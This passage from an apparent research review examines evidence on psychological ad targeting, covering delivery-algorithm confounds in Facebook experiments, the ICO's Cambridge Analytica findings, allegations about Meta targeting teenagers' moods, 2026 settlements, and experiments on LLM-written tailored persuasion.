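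Sharp's narrower point, about anything *extra*, holds up better than his broader one. Neither of the crossed campaigns included a good ad written for everybody, which might have done better or worse than all the tailored ones. His complaint that the effects of psychological targeting beyond clicks are ill defined is harder to reconcile with the 2017 study, which counted purchases and installations.

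### Who saw which ad

Gordon, Johnson and Eckles (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, raised the more serious objection that Facebook's delivery system, rather than random assignment, determined who saw each ad. If the people who saw matched ads were already more likely to buy, the comparison would overstate the ads' effect.

Facebook shows an ad to only some of the audience an advertiser picks. Each time a user is about to see an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach her. The winner depends on the bid and on the ad's relevance, which is largely a prediction of how likely she is to click, buy or otherwise respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

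In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but maintained that the algorithms were unlikely to explain the pattern in their own results. The original paper gives some support for this, since the interactions between audience and ad held up when the researchers controlled for age in the beauty campaign and for age and gender in the crossword campaign.

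An example with invented numbers shows how ad delivery alone could produce what looks like a matching effect. Suppose a crossword app has two equally persuasive ads, Classic and Surprise. For either ad, 20 of every 1,000 regular puzzle players who see it install the app, compared with 3 of every 1,000 other people. Regular players click more on Classic but don't install the app any more often after seeing it, so the delivery system learns to show them Classic. It can do this in the low-openness audience, which includes many regular players, but not in the high-openness audience, which has few.

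| Audience | Ad | Regular players among viewers | Installations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | Classic (matched) | 30% | 8.1 |
| Low openness | Surprise | 10% | 4.7 |
| High openness | Surprise (matched) | 10% | 4.7 |
| High openness | Classic | 10% | 4.7 |

The figure in the top row is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 3. If each combination reaches the same number of people, matched ads average 6.4 installations per 1,000 and mismatched ads 4.7. Matching appears to raise installations by 36%, and the effect appears to come from people low in openness, much as in the real campaign. But no one in the example was more persuaded by an ad that matched her personality. Controlling for age and gender wouldn't reveal the problem if regular players were no older than other people and no more likely to be women.

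To produce the beauty campaign's results, ad delivery would have to send the introverted ads to the better customers in one audience and the extraverted ads to the better customers in the other. This could happen, because the system predicts relevance separately for each pairing of user and ad, but it would take more of a coincidence. The reply is therefore more convincing for the beauty retailer than for the crossword app.

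The spending figures also support this. In the beauty campaign, multiplying purchases by cost per purchase gives between £937 and £988 for each of the four combinations of ad and audience. In the crossword campaign, about $240 was spent showing the low-openness ad to people low in openness, but only about $100 showing them the other ad, which reached half as many of them. *Discrimination Through Optimization*, a study of Facebook's delivery system, found that an ad's budget and its content each significantly changed the mix of people who saw it. Facebook delivered the study's job and housing ads disproportionately to one gender or race even when the researchers set neutral targeting.

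The size of the beauty result is another reason for caution. The introverted ads sold 1.95 times as well as the extraverted ones among introverts, but 0.79 times as well among extraverts. The followers of the two groups of Likes differed by an average of only 0.74 standard deviations on extraversion. If those averages held for the British audiences, and if extraversion alone caused the reversal, the relative sales of the two sets of ads would have to change by a factor of about 3.4 for each standard deviation, with a statistical margin of roughly 1.9 to 5.9. Even 1.9 is a lot to expect from a change of picture and wording. Perhaps the women in the two audiences also differed in tastes that had little to do with extraversion, or ad delivery contributed, or luck made a real effect look bigger than it was. Matz and her co-authors took the weak sorting as a sign that better profiles would produce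 larger effects, but it could equally mean that something besides personality affected sales.

### How common the delivery problem is

When Gordon and his co-authors wrote their letter, there was little direct evidence of how much delivery differed between ads in an experiment. Braun and Schwartz (2024) provided some in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, using a recruitment campaign they ran with the City of Detroit in 2018. They used Facebook's own testing tool, which randomly assigns the ad each user is eligible to see. The delivery system then selects which eligible users are shown the ad. The audience was everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of Detroit City Hall, excluding people in Canada.

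Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. Among the ads unrelated to city jobs, women made up 57.0% of the audience for one against truancy and 50.8% for one promoting a police athletic league. These gaps are modest, but Braun and Schwartz could detect them only because Facebook reported results by gender. They argue that the system relies more on information that Facebook does not report. Balance on gender and age would therefore not prove that two ads had reached similar people.

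They express the size of such a skew as an odds ratio. In the low-openness audience of the crossword example, the odds that a viewer was a regular player were 0.3 ÷ 0.7 for Classic and 0.1 ÷ 0.9 for Surprise, a ratio of about 3.9. An outside advertiser can't calculate this ratio for a real campaign because only the platform knows each viewer's type.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) used Meta's data to examine 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers had compared two or more versions of a campaign. Most of the researchers work for Meta, and three of them own its stock. For each test, they compared the people who had seen the different versions, using 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age group and number of friends, and 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to summarise a user when it ranks ads.

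In 22% of these comparisons, the two groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. For comparison, the introverted Likes in the beauty campaign were 0.2 standard deviations from average on extraversion. Many of the tests compared campaigns with different audiences or budgets, which would reach different people anyway. Burtch and his co-authors therefore narrowed the sample to 46,912 tests in which both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bids. The groups still differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 14.4% of comparisons for conversion campaigns and 5.1% for awareness campaigns. A system designed to find likely buyers has more reason to deliver two ads differently than one designed to reach as many people as possible.

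This means that the critics were describing something routine, but it doesn't establish that delivery distorted the 2017 results, since nobody outside Facebook knows who saw those ads. A published experiment that relies on platform delivery needs evidence that its groups were comparable, which controls for age and gender can't provide.

Braun and Schwartz, in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, advise advertisers to keep using A/B tests if they want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform under the same settings. A retailer that earns more from matched ads on Facebook may not care whether the gain comes from psychology or the delivery system. But anyone who wants to know whether personality-matched messages are more persuasive, or to use them outside Facebook, has to separate the effect of the matching from that of the delivery system.

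### What a cleaner test requires

One apparent solution is to add a control group that sees no ad. Meta's Lift tests do this by running both groups through the same auction, then withholding the ad from the control group at the last moment. Burtch and his co-authors checked 3,204 of these tests and found no meaningful imbalance between the groups, with only 0.16% of differences exceeding 0.2 standard deviations. A Lift test can therefore reliably measure how many purchases an ad caused among the people it reached.

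A control group can't show that one ad is better written than another. Suppose a quiet ad causes 10 extra purchases per 100,000 among the people Facebook chose for it, and a lively ad causes 6 per 100,000 among a different group. Both figures are accurate, but the quiet ad could have done better because of its audience. Braun and Schwartz make this point about their Detroit campaign, which had control groups.

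The alternative is to limit the delivery system's choices as much as possible. Burtch and his co-authors recommend giving every version the same audience, schedule, budget and bids, choosing by hand where the ads appear, and telling Facebook to maximize reach instead of sales. They also suggest using one still image per version and showing it to each person about once. Very few advertisers work this way. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest conditions the researchers could check, and a search of the previous two years found another 17. In the first three, no difference exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In the other 17, no ordinary characteristic differed by more than that, but about 3% of the 72 numbers did.

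Burtch followed the full procedure in a study of appeals to investors. Five versions of an ad, shown only in the Facebook news feed, appeared more than 1.8 million times over four days. A check of 1% of those appearances found no sign that the versions had reached different kinds of people. A fair comparison of ad content on Facebook therefore seems possible, though Burtch and his co-authors warn that no settings guarantee balance. They suggest that outsiders, who can see only age and gender, distrust any test in which the t-statistic for either exceeds 1.5, a stricter limit than the usual 2 or so.

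A test of personality matching could use the same method within each audience. Personalities can't be assigned at random, but only the ads would need to be. If the two sets of beauty ads really differed among extraverts by as much as they seemed to in 2017, a new test would need about 2.25 million extraverts per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly three times as many as the original campaign reached. Asking Facebook to optimize for reach would probably raise that number, because the ads would go to more people who were never likely to buy.

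## What leaked documents and official inquiries show about Facebook, Instagram and Cambridge Analytica

The firms in the 2017 Facebook experiments let researchers publish their sales figures. Companies that sell targeting rarely do that, so most of what outsiders know about how targeting is used in business and politics comes from leaks, whistleblowers and official investigations. These sources can show what data a company held and what it promised clients, but they seldom show which messages reached which people, and almost never whether the messages worked. Public debate has centred on Cambridge Analytica's profiling of American voters and the allegation that Facebook helped advertisers reach teenagers when they felt low.

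### How Kogan's app gathered the data

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017. The ICO (2020) gave its final account in a letter from the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, to a parliamentary committee. Her staff examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct Cambridge Analytica's methods from what they could recover. Several senior figures refused to be interviewed. Cambridge Analytica was the brand name that the SCL group of companies mostly used, and the ICO largely treats the two as one.

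The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. His app, thisisyourdigitallife, gave people a personality quiz and asked for permission to read their Facebook data, including their Likes. It also collected data about their Facebook friends, except those whose privacy settings restricted such sharing. Facebook estimated that the app had gathered data on up to 87 million people, though only about 300,000 had used it.

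In April 2014 Facebook changed its platform to reduce the data apps could collect about users and their friends, but gave existing apps a grace period. In May Kogan applied for access beyond that period, saying he needed it for research. Facebook refused because this would have broken its terms of service, but it left the app running for the rest of the grace period. Around 4 June, Kogan's new company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell the data, or scores modelled from it, to SCL. The ICO found that he had set up the company mainly to fulfil this contract.

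Kogan's app could do all this because Facebook's platform let outside developers access data about users' friends. *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) describes an internal Facebook report that came out in later litigation. The report showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries including China, Russia and Iran had had access to user data. Kogan's case was unusual because of who bought the data and what they wanted to do with it.

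### From quiz answers to voter records

Kogan had quiz answers from the app's users but only Facebook data about their friends. He could fit a model to the users' data, much as Kosinski and his co-authors had done in 2013, then apply it to the friends. The ICO thought Kogan was building on his own earlier work.

A campaign needs to know which voter a personality score belongs to, so Global Science Research and SCL compared names, dates of birth and locations in the Facebook data with those in SCL's existing voter and consumer files. When they found the same person in both, they added the new information to SCL's record. Kogan's first four batches, in the autumn of 2014, covered about 2.1 million American voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million. A completed record could contain a voter's name, address, age and voter ID, along with estimates of how often she voted and for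 which party, and her predicted personality traits.

Cambridge Analytica then ran machine learning on the data about these 30 million people to predict more scores, including partisanship, and applied the scores to everyone in its database. Some scores concerned Likes such as "the Bible", "gay rights" and "Re-elect President Obama in 2012". The company used the scores to find clusters of similar people that could serve as segments for political advertising.

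Personality made up a very small part of all this data. The ICO found evidence that the company's holdings in September 2015 included the following:

| Data | People covered | Data points per person |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | 160 million | About 50 |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | 160 million | About 500 |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 100 million | 3,000 |
| Facebook Likes | 30 million | 570 |
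| "Psychographic inventories" | 30 million | 10 |

Someone in all five sets would have had about 4,130 data points, only 10 of them psychographic, while someone in only the first two would have had about 550. SCL's marketing material claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO had no complete list of the data, but it thought this claim may have been exaggerated.

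### What Cambridge Analytica delivered

The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica used mostly standard tools, although its leaders promoted its methods as powerful. Staff downloaded free software libraries, tried several common types of model and kept whichever predicted best, and the investigators saw no proprietary technology in this work. They accepted that the models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but thought accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone else. Even the better predictions from Facebook Likes in published research correctly placed people in the upper or lower half of the population on a trait only about two thirds of the time.

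In internal messages, some employees also doubted the accuracy of the predictions and worried that the company's public statements overstated what it could do. These messages deserve more weight than the marketing material, since employees had no obvious reason to criticise the product to one another. They also deserve more weight than what the company's leaders said in their own defence after the scandal broke, when it suited them to make the work sound harmless.

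Clients received some fairly ordinary campaign services. SCL commissioned the Canadian company AggregateIQ to build Ripon, a tool for organising canvassing door to door, by telephone and by email, for the 2014 midterm elections. That October, AggregateIQ also placed online advertisements for SCL's clients, including on Facebook. It did similar software work for SCL during the 2015 and 2016 presidential primaries.

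The ICO understood that some of the Facebook advertising went to groups of voters chosen with the help of the profiling. This is evidence of microtargeting based partly on inferred profiles, but it doesn't show how much the personality scores contributed. The profiles also contained party, voting history and consumer data, and a campaign could have chosen its audience from those alone. The letter does not describe any advertisement written for one personality type and delivered to people predicted to have it, which is what Matz and colleagues did for the beauty retailer.

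### The 2016 election and the Brexit referendum

The ICO suspected that campaigners had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 presidential election, but it could not determine from the digital evidence which data they had used or whether any particular part of a campaign had used it. It found signs that the company had applied similar models, which included predicted personality traits, to data from the Republican National Committee.

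The inquiry did not try to determine whether the advertising changed anyone's vote. Denham's office enforces data protection law, which a company can break even if its advertisements persuade nobody. To estimate an effect on votes, researchers would need to know who saw each advertisement and how similar people who had not seen it behaved. A company's servers are unlikely to hold data on how that second group behaved. The reconstruction also left out SCL's work for commercial clients, and the ICO referred reports that the data may have been accessed from Russia to the National Crime Agency because they fell outside its remit.

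The ICO was much firmer about the Brexit referendum. It concluded that nobody could have used the data Kogan gave SCL in the referendum, because the data concerned registered American voters. It found evidence that the company intended in 2014 to target British voters through the same process, but no sign that it went ahead. Cambridge Analytica also looked at membership data from the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union. Denham's letter calls this "initial enquiries", while the annex describes limited work for Leave.EU, one of the campaign groups. By either description, it involved no data from Kogan's app.

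AggregateIQ's role has probably added to the confusion. The company worked for SCL in America and also placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave, a different campaign group. It used personal data from Vote Leave to build lookalike audiences with Facebook's standard tools. In some of its projects, AggregateIQ sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed. These are forms of microtargeting, but they did not require estimating anyone's personality.

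This evidence does not show that Cambridge Analytica was decisive in 2016. That claim would require proof that its advertisements changed enough votes, and investigators with 700 terabytes of data could not establish which advertisements had used Kogan's data. Randomised trials are needed to test whether tailored political messages persuade people at all.

The ICO came close to clearing Cambridge Analytica only on the narrow question of its part in the referendum. It confirmed that the company had bought profiles of about 30 million voters, built in large part from the data of people who had never used the app. It also prosecuted SCL Elections for failing to comply with an enforcement notice, and SCL Elections was fined £18,000. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty. Alexander Nix, a director of SCL Elections, received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director.

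The investigators were also working with an incomplete record. In April 2017 Nix certified to Facebook that SCL had permanently deleted the data from Kogan's app. Around that time, employees ran scripts to remove more of it from linked databases and backups, and they were later unsure how well the deletion had worked. The company was right to delete data it shouldn't have had, but doing so also destroyed evidence of how it had used the data. The investigators' failure to trace the data to particular advertisements is therefore weak evidence that campaigns made little use of it.

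### What the American settlements covered

American authorities concentrated on Facebook's handling of the data. The newspaper Dawn reports that in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to end a Federal Trade Commission investigation into its privacy practices, and $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission claims that it had misled investors about the misuse of users' data. The company later settled a class action by users for $725 million.

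Forty-eight states and territories settled similar claims in August 2026 as part of a much larger agreement about children's safety. The Cambridge Analytica claims accounted for about $459 million, bringing the total of the four payments to about $6.3 billion. According to the Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*, these claims concerned Facebook's sharing of users' nonpublic information with third parties before the 2016 election.

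The authorities' complaints were about privacy and disclosure, and would have been the same if Cambridge Analytica's advertisements had persuaded nobody, so such sums don't measure how dangerous the profiling was. Kint, who heads a trade association for digital publishers, also points out that the states gave up claims based on facts they don't yet know. He warns against mistaking a settlement for a complete account of what happened.

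### The 2017 document about teenagers' moods

The second case began on 1 May 2017, when the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who joined Facebook in 2011 and worked on public policy there, later described the document in a memoir. *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025), her written answers to the US Senate, includes a question that quotes the passage. In the memoir, she wrote that Facebook was offering advertisers the chance to target 13- to 17-year-olds on Facebook and Instagram when they felt "worthless", "insecure" or "like a failure", or when they were worried about their bodies.

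Facebook called the newspaper's premise misleading. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), it said that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis on anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used it to target ads. But Facebook acknowledged that it had shared the research with an advertiser and that the work had not gone through its normal review.

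Both sides therefore agree that Facebook studied users' expressions of feeling and gave the results to an advertiser, but they disagree about whether this amounted to an offer to target teenagers by mood. Aggregated data could have been enough for crude targeting of this kind. If Facebook had told a cosmetics company that 14-year-olds write most about feeling unattractive on Sunday evenings, the company could have bought advertisements for all 14-year-olds at that time, using only age and a schedule.

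In that invented case, Facebook could truthfully say that it offered no tool for targeting emotions and that the data was anonymous. Only its statement that nobody had used the analysis to target ads would be false. An outsider would have trouble checking this, because the evidence would be in the advertiser's plans and Facebook's delivery records. The public has only an account of a document about research and sales, and the company's denial that the research went any further.

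### Wynn-Williams's allegations

Wynn-Williams went further in 2025, when she gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee and answered its written questions. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, summarised her most specific allegation in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (Grassley, 2025). According to the letter, Meta could tell when a girl aged 13 to 17 had taken down a selfie or used words that suggested she was depressed. Meta would then tell advertisers, who could show her ads for weight-loss supplements or beauty products.

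In her written answers, Wynn-Williams calls emotional targeting "widespread throughout my years at Meta". She says the company worked out people's emotional states from their photos, comments, private conversations and posts, including deleted ones, combined this with information from data brokers, and sold advertisers access to those people. She spent many hours with senior executives and could not recall any of them showing concern about exploiting teenagers for profit, though she says they did worry that the public would find out.

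She was in a good position to hear how executives discussed the subject, but policy staff don't run advertising campaigns, and she names no advertiser or campaign in her written answers. She cites two documents on the practice itself, a patent application and a 2016 article about Facebook marketing research on how brands could "tap into" the emotions of Australians and New Zealanders. Advertisers have always tried to appeal to emotions, and advice on how to do it is different from a system that detects when a particular girl is sad.

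### What the patent proves

The application is titled "Determining User Personality Characteristics from Social Networking System Communications and Characteristics". Wynn-Williams says Meta first filed it more than a decade ago and that it describes how the company can determine traits including emotional stability.

A patent applicant has to explain how an invention would work but doesn't have to build it, and large companies patent many ideas that they never turn into products. This application is good evidence that Facebook had thought about inferring personality from what users write and considered the method worth protecting. It can't show that Facebook used the method in its advertising system or sold the results. It also doesn't prove that the method is accurate, because patent examiners don't test whether personality scores match questionnaire results.

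Even as evidence of intent, the application doesn't match the allegation well. Emotional stability is a lasting trait, but to reach a girl just after she deleted a photograph, as alleged, Meta would need to detect a temporary state.

### The internal messages

The strongest evidence against Facebook's denial is a set of messages, quoted by Grassley, in which its own employees discussed how to respond to the article in *The Australian*. Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, asked whether it was true that "we can't confirm that we don't target on the basis of insecurity" or how someone was feeling. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

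In another exchange, an employee mentioned seeing a research topic about young mothers and their emotional state, and called the matter "a slippery slope" because there was "some level of [behavioral] targeting". The brackets are in Grassley's letter. If "behavioral" is the right reading, the employee may have meant ordinary behavioural targeting, which can pick up mood indirectly. That would explain the worry about a slippery slope.

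Grassley concludes that the public statement "appears misleading". The messages do show that two senior people knew the company couldn't give a broader assurance than the one it published. Readers would probably have taken the statement to mean that feelings played no part in who saw which ad, and Sherman's answer suggests that Facebook couldn't say so. But he said only that Facebook couldn't confirm it didn't target ads this way, not that it did. He may have known of such targeting, or he may have had no way to rule it out in a system that makes its own predictions from very large amounts of data.

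The second possibility is realistic. If girls who have just deleted a selfie click on beauty advertisements more often than other girls do, a delivery system designed to find likely clickers could learn this without any label for sadness, and without Meta telling an advertiser anything about a particular girl. A girl who had just deleted a selfie would then see much the same advertisements as in Wynn-Williams's account. Facebook would still be right that it offered no tool for targeting emotions, as would Kaplan and Sherman that they couldn't promise more.

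Deliberate emotional targeting would probably appear in a sales presentation, an advertiser's order or a category in Facebook's software, while this accidental kind would appear only in the delivery system's predictions and records of who saw which ads. Grassley asked Meta for its contracts and communications with advertisers about targeting by emotional state, which could have helped to show whether any such targeting was deliberate. According to his letter, Meta had answered Wynn-Williams's allegations by pointing to its 2017 statement. That statement was written in the present tense and was eight years old by then, and its claim that nobody used the analysis for ads covers only one Australian researcher's work.

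### Limits on targeting teenagers

In July 2021 Facebook announced that advertisers could target users under 18 on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger only by age, location and gender. They could no longer use teenagers' interests or their activity on other apps and websites, so they could not target teenagers the way the tea firm had targeted adults.

The limits applied to what advertisers could choose, and critics soon turned to what Facebook's own system did afterwards. Four months later, the advocacy groups Fairplay, Global Action Plan and Reset Australia published a study by Elena Yi-Ching Ho and Rys Farthing, who had set up fake accounts for users aged 13 and 16. According to a letter to Zuckerberg from Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Kathy Castor and Lori Trahan, published on the U.S. Senate website (2021), the researchers found that Facebook was still collecting information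 about the accounts' browsing, searches and purchases. They concluded that it used this data to show teenagers the advertisements they were most likely to respond to.

The three legislators wrote that Facebook's statements about its limits "appear misleading". As with the 2017 denial, the dispute depends on what counts as targeting. An advertiser might ask only for girls aged 13 to 17 in Ohio, and the delivery system would then decide which of those girls saw the advertisement. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, had told a Senate committee that gender, age and location were now the only ways to target young people. Her statement describes the advertiser's options accurately but omits the delivery system's selection, which may matter more to the girls.

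Fake accounts work well for finding out what data a platform collects, but less well for showing how the platform uses it, because researchers can see the advertisements an account receives but not the predictions used to select them. The legislators wrote, with some caution, that Facebook "may be" continuing to facilitate targeted advertising to young teenagers. They asked the company what data its delivery system used for users under 18, and whether the system had ever shown them advertisements for weight loss, nicotine or alcohol.

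### The 2026 cases against Meta

In 2026 Meta lost or settled several large cases about young users, mainly over addictive design and child safety rather than the alleged emotional targeting. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations of state law.

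In a second phase of the trial, a judge considered remedies. In August, he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services for young people, according to *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). He also ordered the company to improve its tools for estimating users' ages and to delete personal information it had collected from children under 13. Meta said it would appeal.

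Later that month, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, about a week after a trial began in California. According to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026), Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if other companies, including TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, agree to similar terms. A federal judge approved the agreement on 26 August. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

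The states had accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists remedies for these complaints, including a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., hidden like counts, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block.

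Few of the terms deal with advertising. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Meta may keep some data about children under 13 to train the model that detects them, but may not use it to target or deliver ads. Teenagers can choose a chronological home feed of posts from accounts they follow. California's list does not include a ban on using teenagers' behaviour to choose which ads they see. The privacy group EPIC said in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more would be needed to address Meta's "abusive underlying data practices".

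Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, traces the states' investigation of Meta to newspaper reports, beginning in 2021, that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially girls'. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. This evidence makes it more believable that Meta would have tolerated advertising that exploited insecurity, but the company could have studied how Instagram made girls feel, and kept them on it for longer, without selling advertisers access to those who felt worst.

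Neither Ortutay's report nor the California Attorney General's announcement mentions an internal document about ads aimed at teenagers' moods. Both are short summaries of a case with a very large record, so the evidence could still include one. More evidence may also come out in the thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, which the settlement did not end.

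## Randomised tests of written messages tailored to the reader

Investigators could not show whether Cambridge Analytica's messages changed anyone's mind, and the field experiments on Facebook did not establish who had seen which ad. Survey experiments avoid both problems. Researchers write several versions of a message, randomly assign participants to read one, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards, so any difference in answers beyond chance comes from the messages. The drawback is that paid participants read messages they might have scrolled past at home, and they usually give their opinion within minutes.

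### The average effect of matching

A meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 experiments on motivational matching that were available by December 2018. The experiments had 206,482 participants and yielded 5,251 estimates of how matching affected attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Matched messages were more persuasive on average (r = 0.20). This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the average person who read a matched message would be more persuaded than about 66% of those who read the comparison message.

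Many of these experiments had little in common with psychological targeting online. In some, researchers put participants in a certain frame of mind and then matched the message to it. In others, they matched the message to the product, for example by praising the taste of chocolate. The average effect was 0.22 when researchers created the relevant motive, 0.17 when they measured it, and 0.14 when they inferred it from a proxy such as nationality. An advertiser who guesses at introversion from Likes also relies on a proxy, although the difference between 0.17 and 0.14 could be due to chance.

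The effects also varied widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about half of all matching effects would be 0.20 or higher. In about a tenth, the matched message would do clearly worse, with an effect of −0.20 or lower. Matching worked better for consumer products than for health, and better for short messages shown once than for more elaborate programmes.

An average like this can be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. The meta-analysis included dissertations, which students must write up whatever they find, and their results did not differ overall from those of published articles. Most other checks for bias also found little. Interaction effects, which test whether a message's effect depends on the reader's characteristics, were the exception. Many of these results lay close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, a sign that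 researchers may have reported them selectively. Since experimenters commonly use interactions to test for matching, the average for those tests may be somewhat inflated.

### Messages matched to personality

Several experiments have directly tested tailoring messages to personality. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zarouali and colleagues found that political ads persuaded people more when they matched the reader's personality.

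Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four online studies in Britain on a single trait, openness. They picked ten real political ads from Facebook and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated every ad's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and answered a questionnaire about their own openness. The researchers then calculated a mismatch score for each pairing of person and ad:

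mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the average, so a mismatch of 0 is a perfect fit.

In the first two studies, with 440 and 804 participants, each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered an ad's rating by 0.07 and 0.08 points. In the other two, with about 800 participants each, OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect was 0.01 points with GPT-3, which could be chance, and 0.03 with ChatGPT. The largest of these effects, 0.08 points, is 2% of the scale's range.

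Simchon and his co-authors argue that small effects matter in large populations. Their simulation estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000, and they noted that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad crossed the midpoint of the scale, and a voter can find an ad fairly persuasive and still vote as planned. To defend using ratings, the researchers cite a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but that correlation is too weak to estimate votes from ratings.

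Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found larger effects with a different method. They asked GPT-3 to write iPhone ads for people at the high and low ends of four Big Five traits, using prompts as simple as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". They left out neuroticism because a calm, reassuring ad should appeal to anxious and relaxed people alike. Participants saw each pair of ads together and marked on an 11-point scale which was more effective. The table shows how far preferences moved toward the high-trait ad, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation that a person scored higher on the trait:

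| Trait | First study (120 people) | Second study (471 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (could be chance) | 0.00 |

All three clear effects were smaller in the larger study, which is probably the better guide. Showing the ads side by side also makes the contrast obvious, whereas someone scrolling through Facebook sees one ad at a time. The paper reports seven experiments with a total of 1,788 participants, including tests of appeals for exercise and climate action, and concludes that personalised messages were more influential.

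An advertiser can't tell from these preferences alone which ad to show each group. Extraverts may like the lively ad more than introverts do while both groups still prefer the quiet one. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, the 2026 research on smartwatches and vaccination, found several such cases. Overall, participants preferred the smartwatch ad that GPT-4 had written for people low in openness. It described one-tap access to health data, calls and payments, while the version for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said less about what it did.

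The researchers suspected that tailored content had replaced the reasons to buy the product. In a second experiment, they told the model which features every version had to mention and let it vary only the style. Matching effects then appeared for several traits and topics. A third experiment again found that some messages did best with everyone, such as lively ones for music festivals and warm ones for donations. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* concludes that a campaign should check what suits the topic before tailoring to the reader.

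### Messages matched to demographics and politics

Studies of political microtargeting have mostly used facts such as age and party instead of personality. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested existing messages and used machine learning to work out which ones persuaded whom, rather than writing messages for particular kinds of people. In their first experiment, targeting this way was about 70% more persuasive than the untargeted strategies they compared it with. But the advantage differed considerably between the two policies they studied, and was smaller in a second experiment.

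According to MIT Sloan, targeting on a combination of attributes, such as ideology, age and moral values, worked no better than targeting on one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." Given the 70% gain from targeting, Rand seems to have meant that the additional attributes didn't help. A campaign that knew one useful fact about each voter, such as her party, would have had little reason to buy a detailed profile.

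Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 could do better by writing a new message for each reader. Their 8,587 participants first gave details such as their age, education, religion and party. Some then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written using up to nine of these details. Others read one tailored to false details, or one that GPT-4 had written without any information about the reader, and a control group read no persuasive message. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved people compared with the control group:

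| Issue | Correctly tailored | Falsely tailored | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Untargeted messages did best on average, though their lead over correctly tailored ones could be due to chance. They did significantly better on China and NATO. Each extra detail GPT-4 was given about the reader added only 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people, but no other group stood out.

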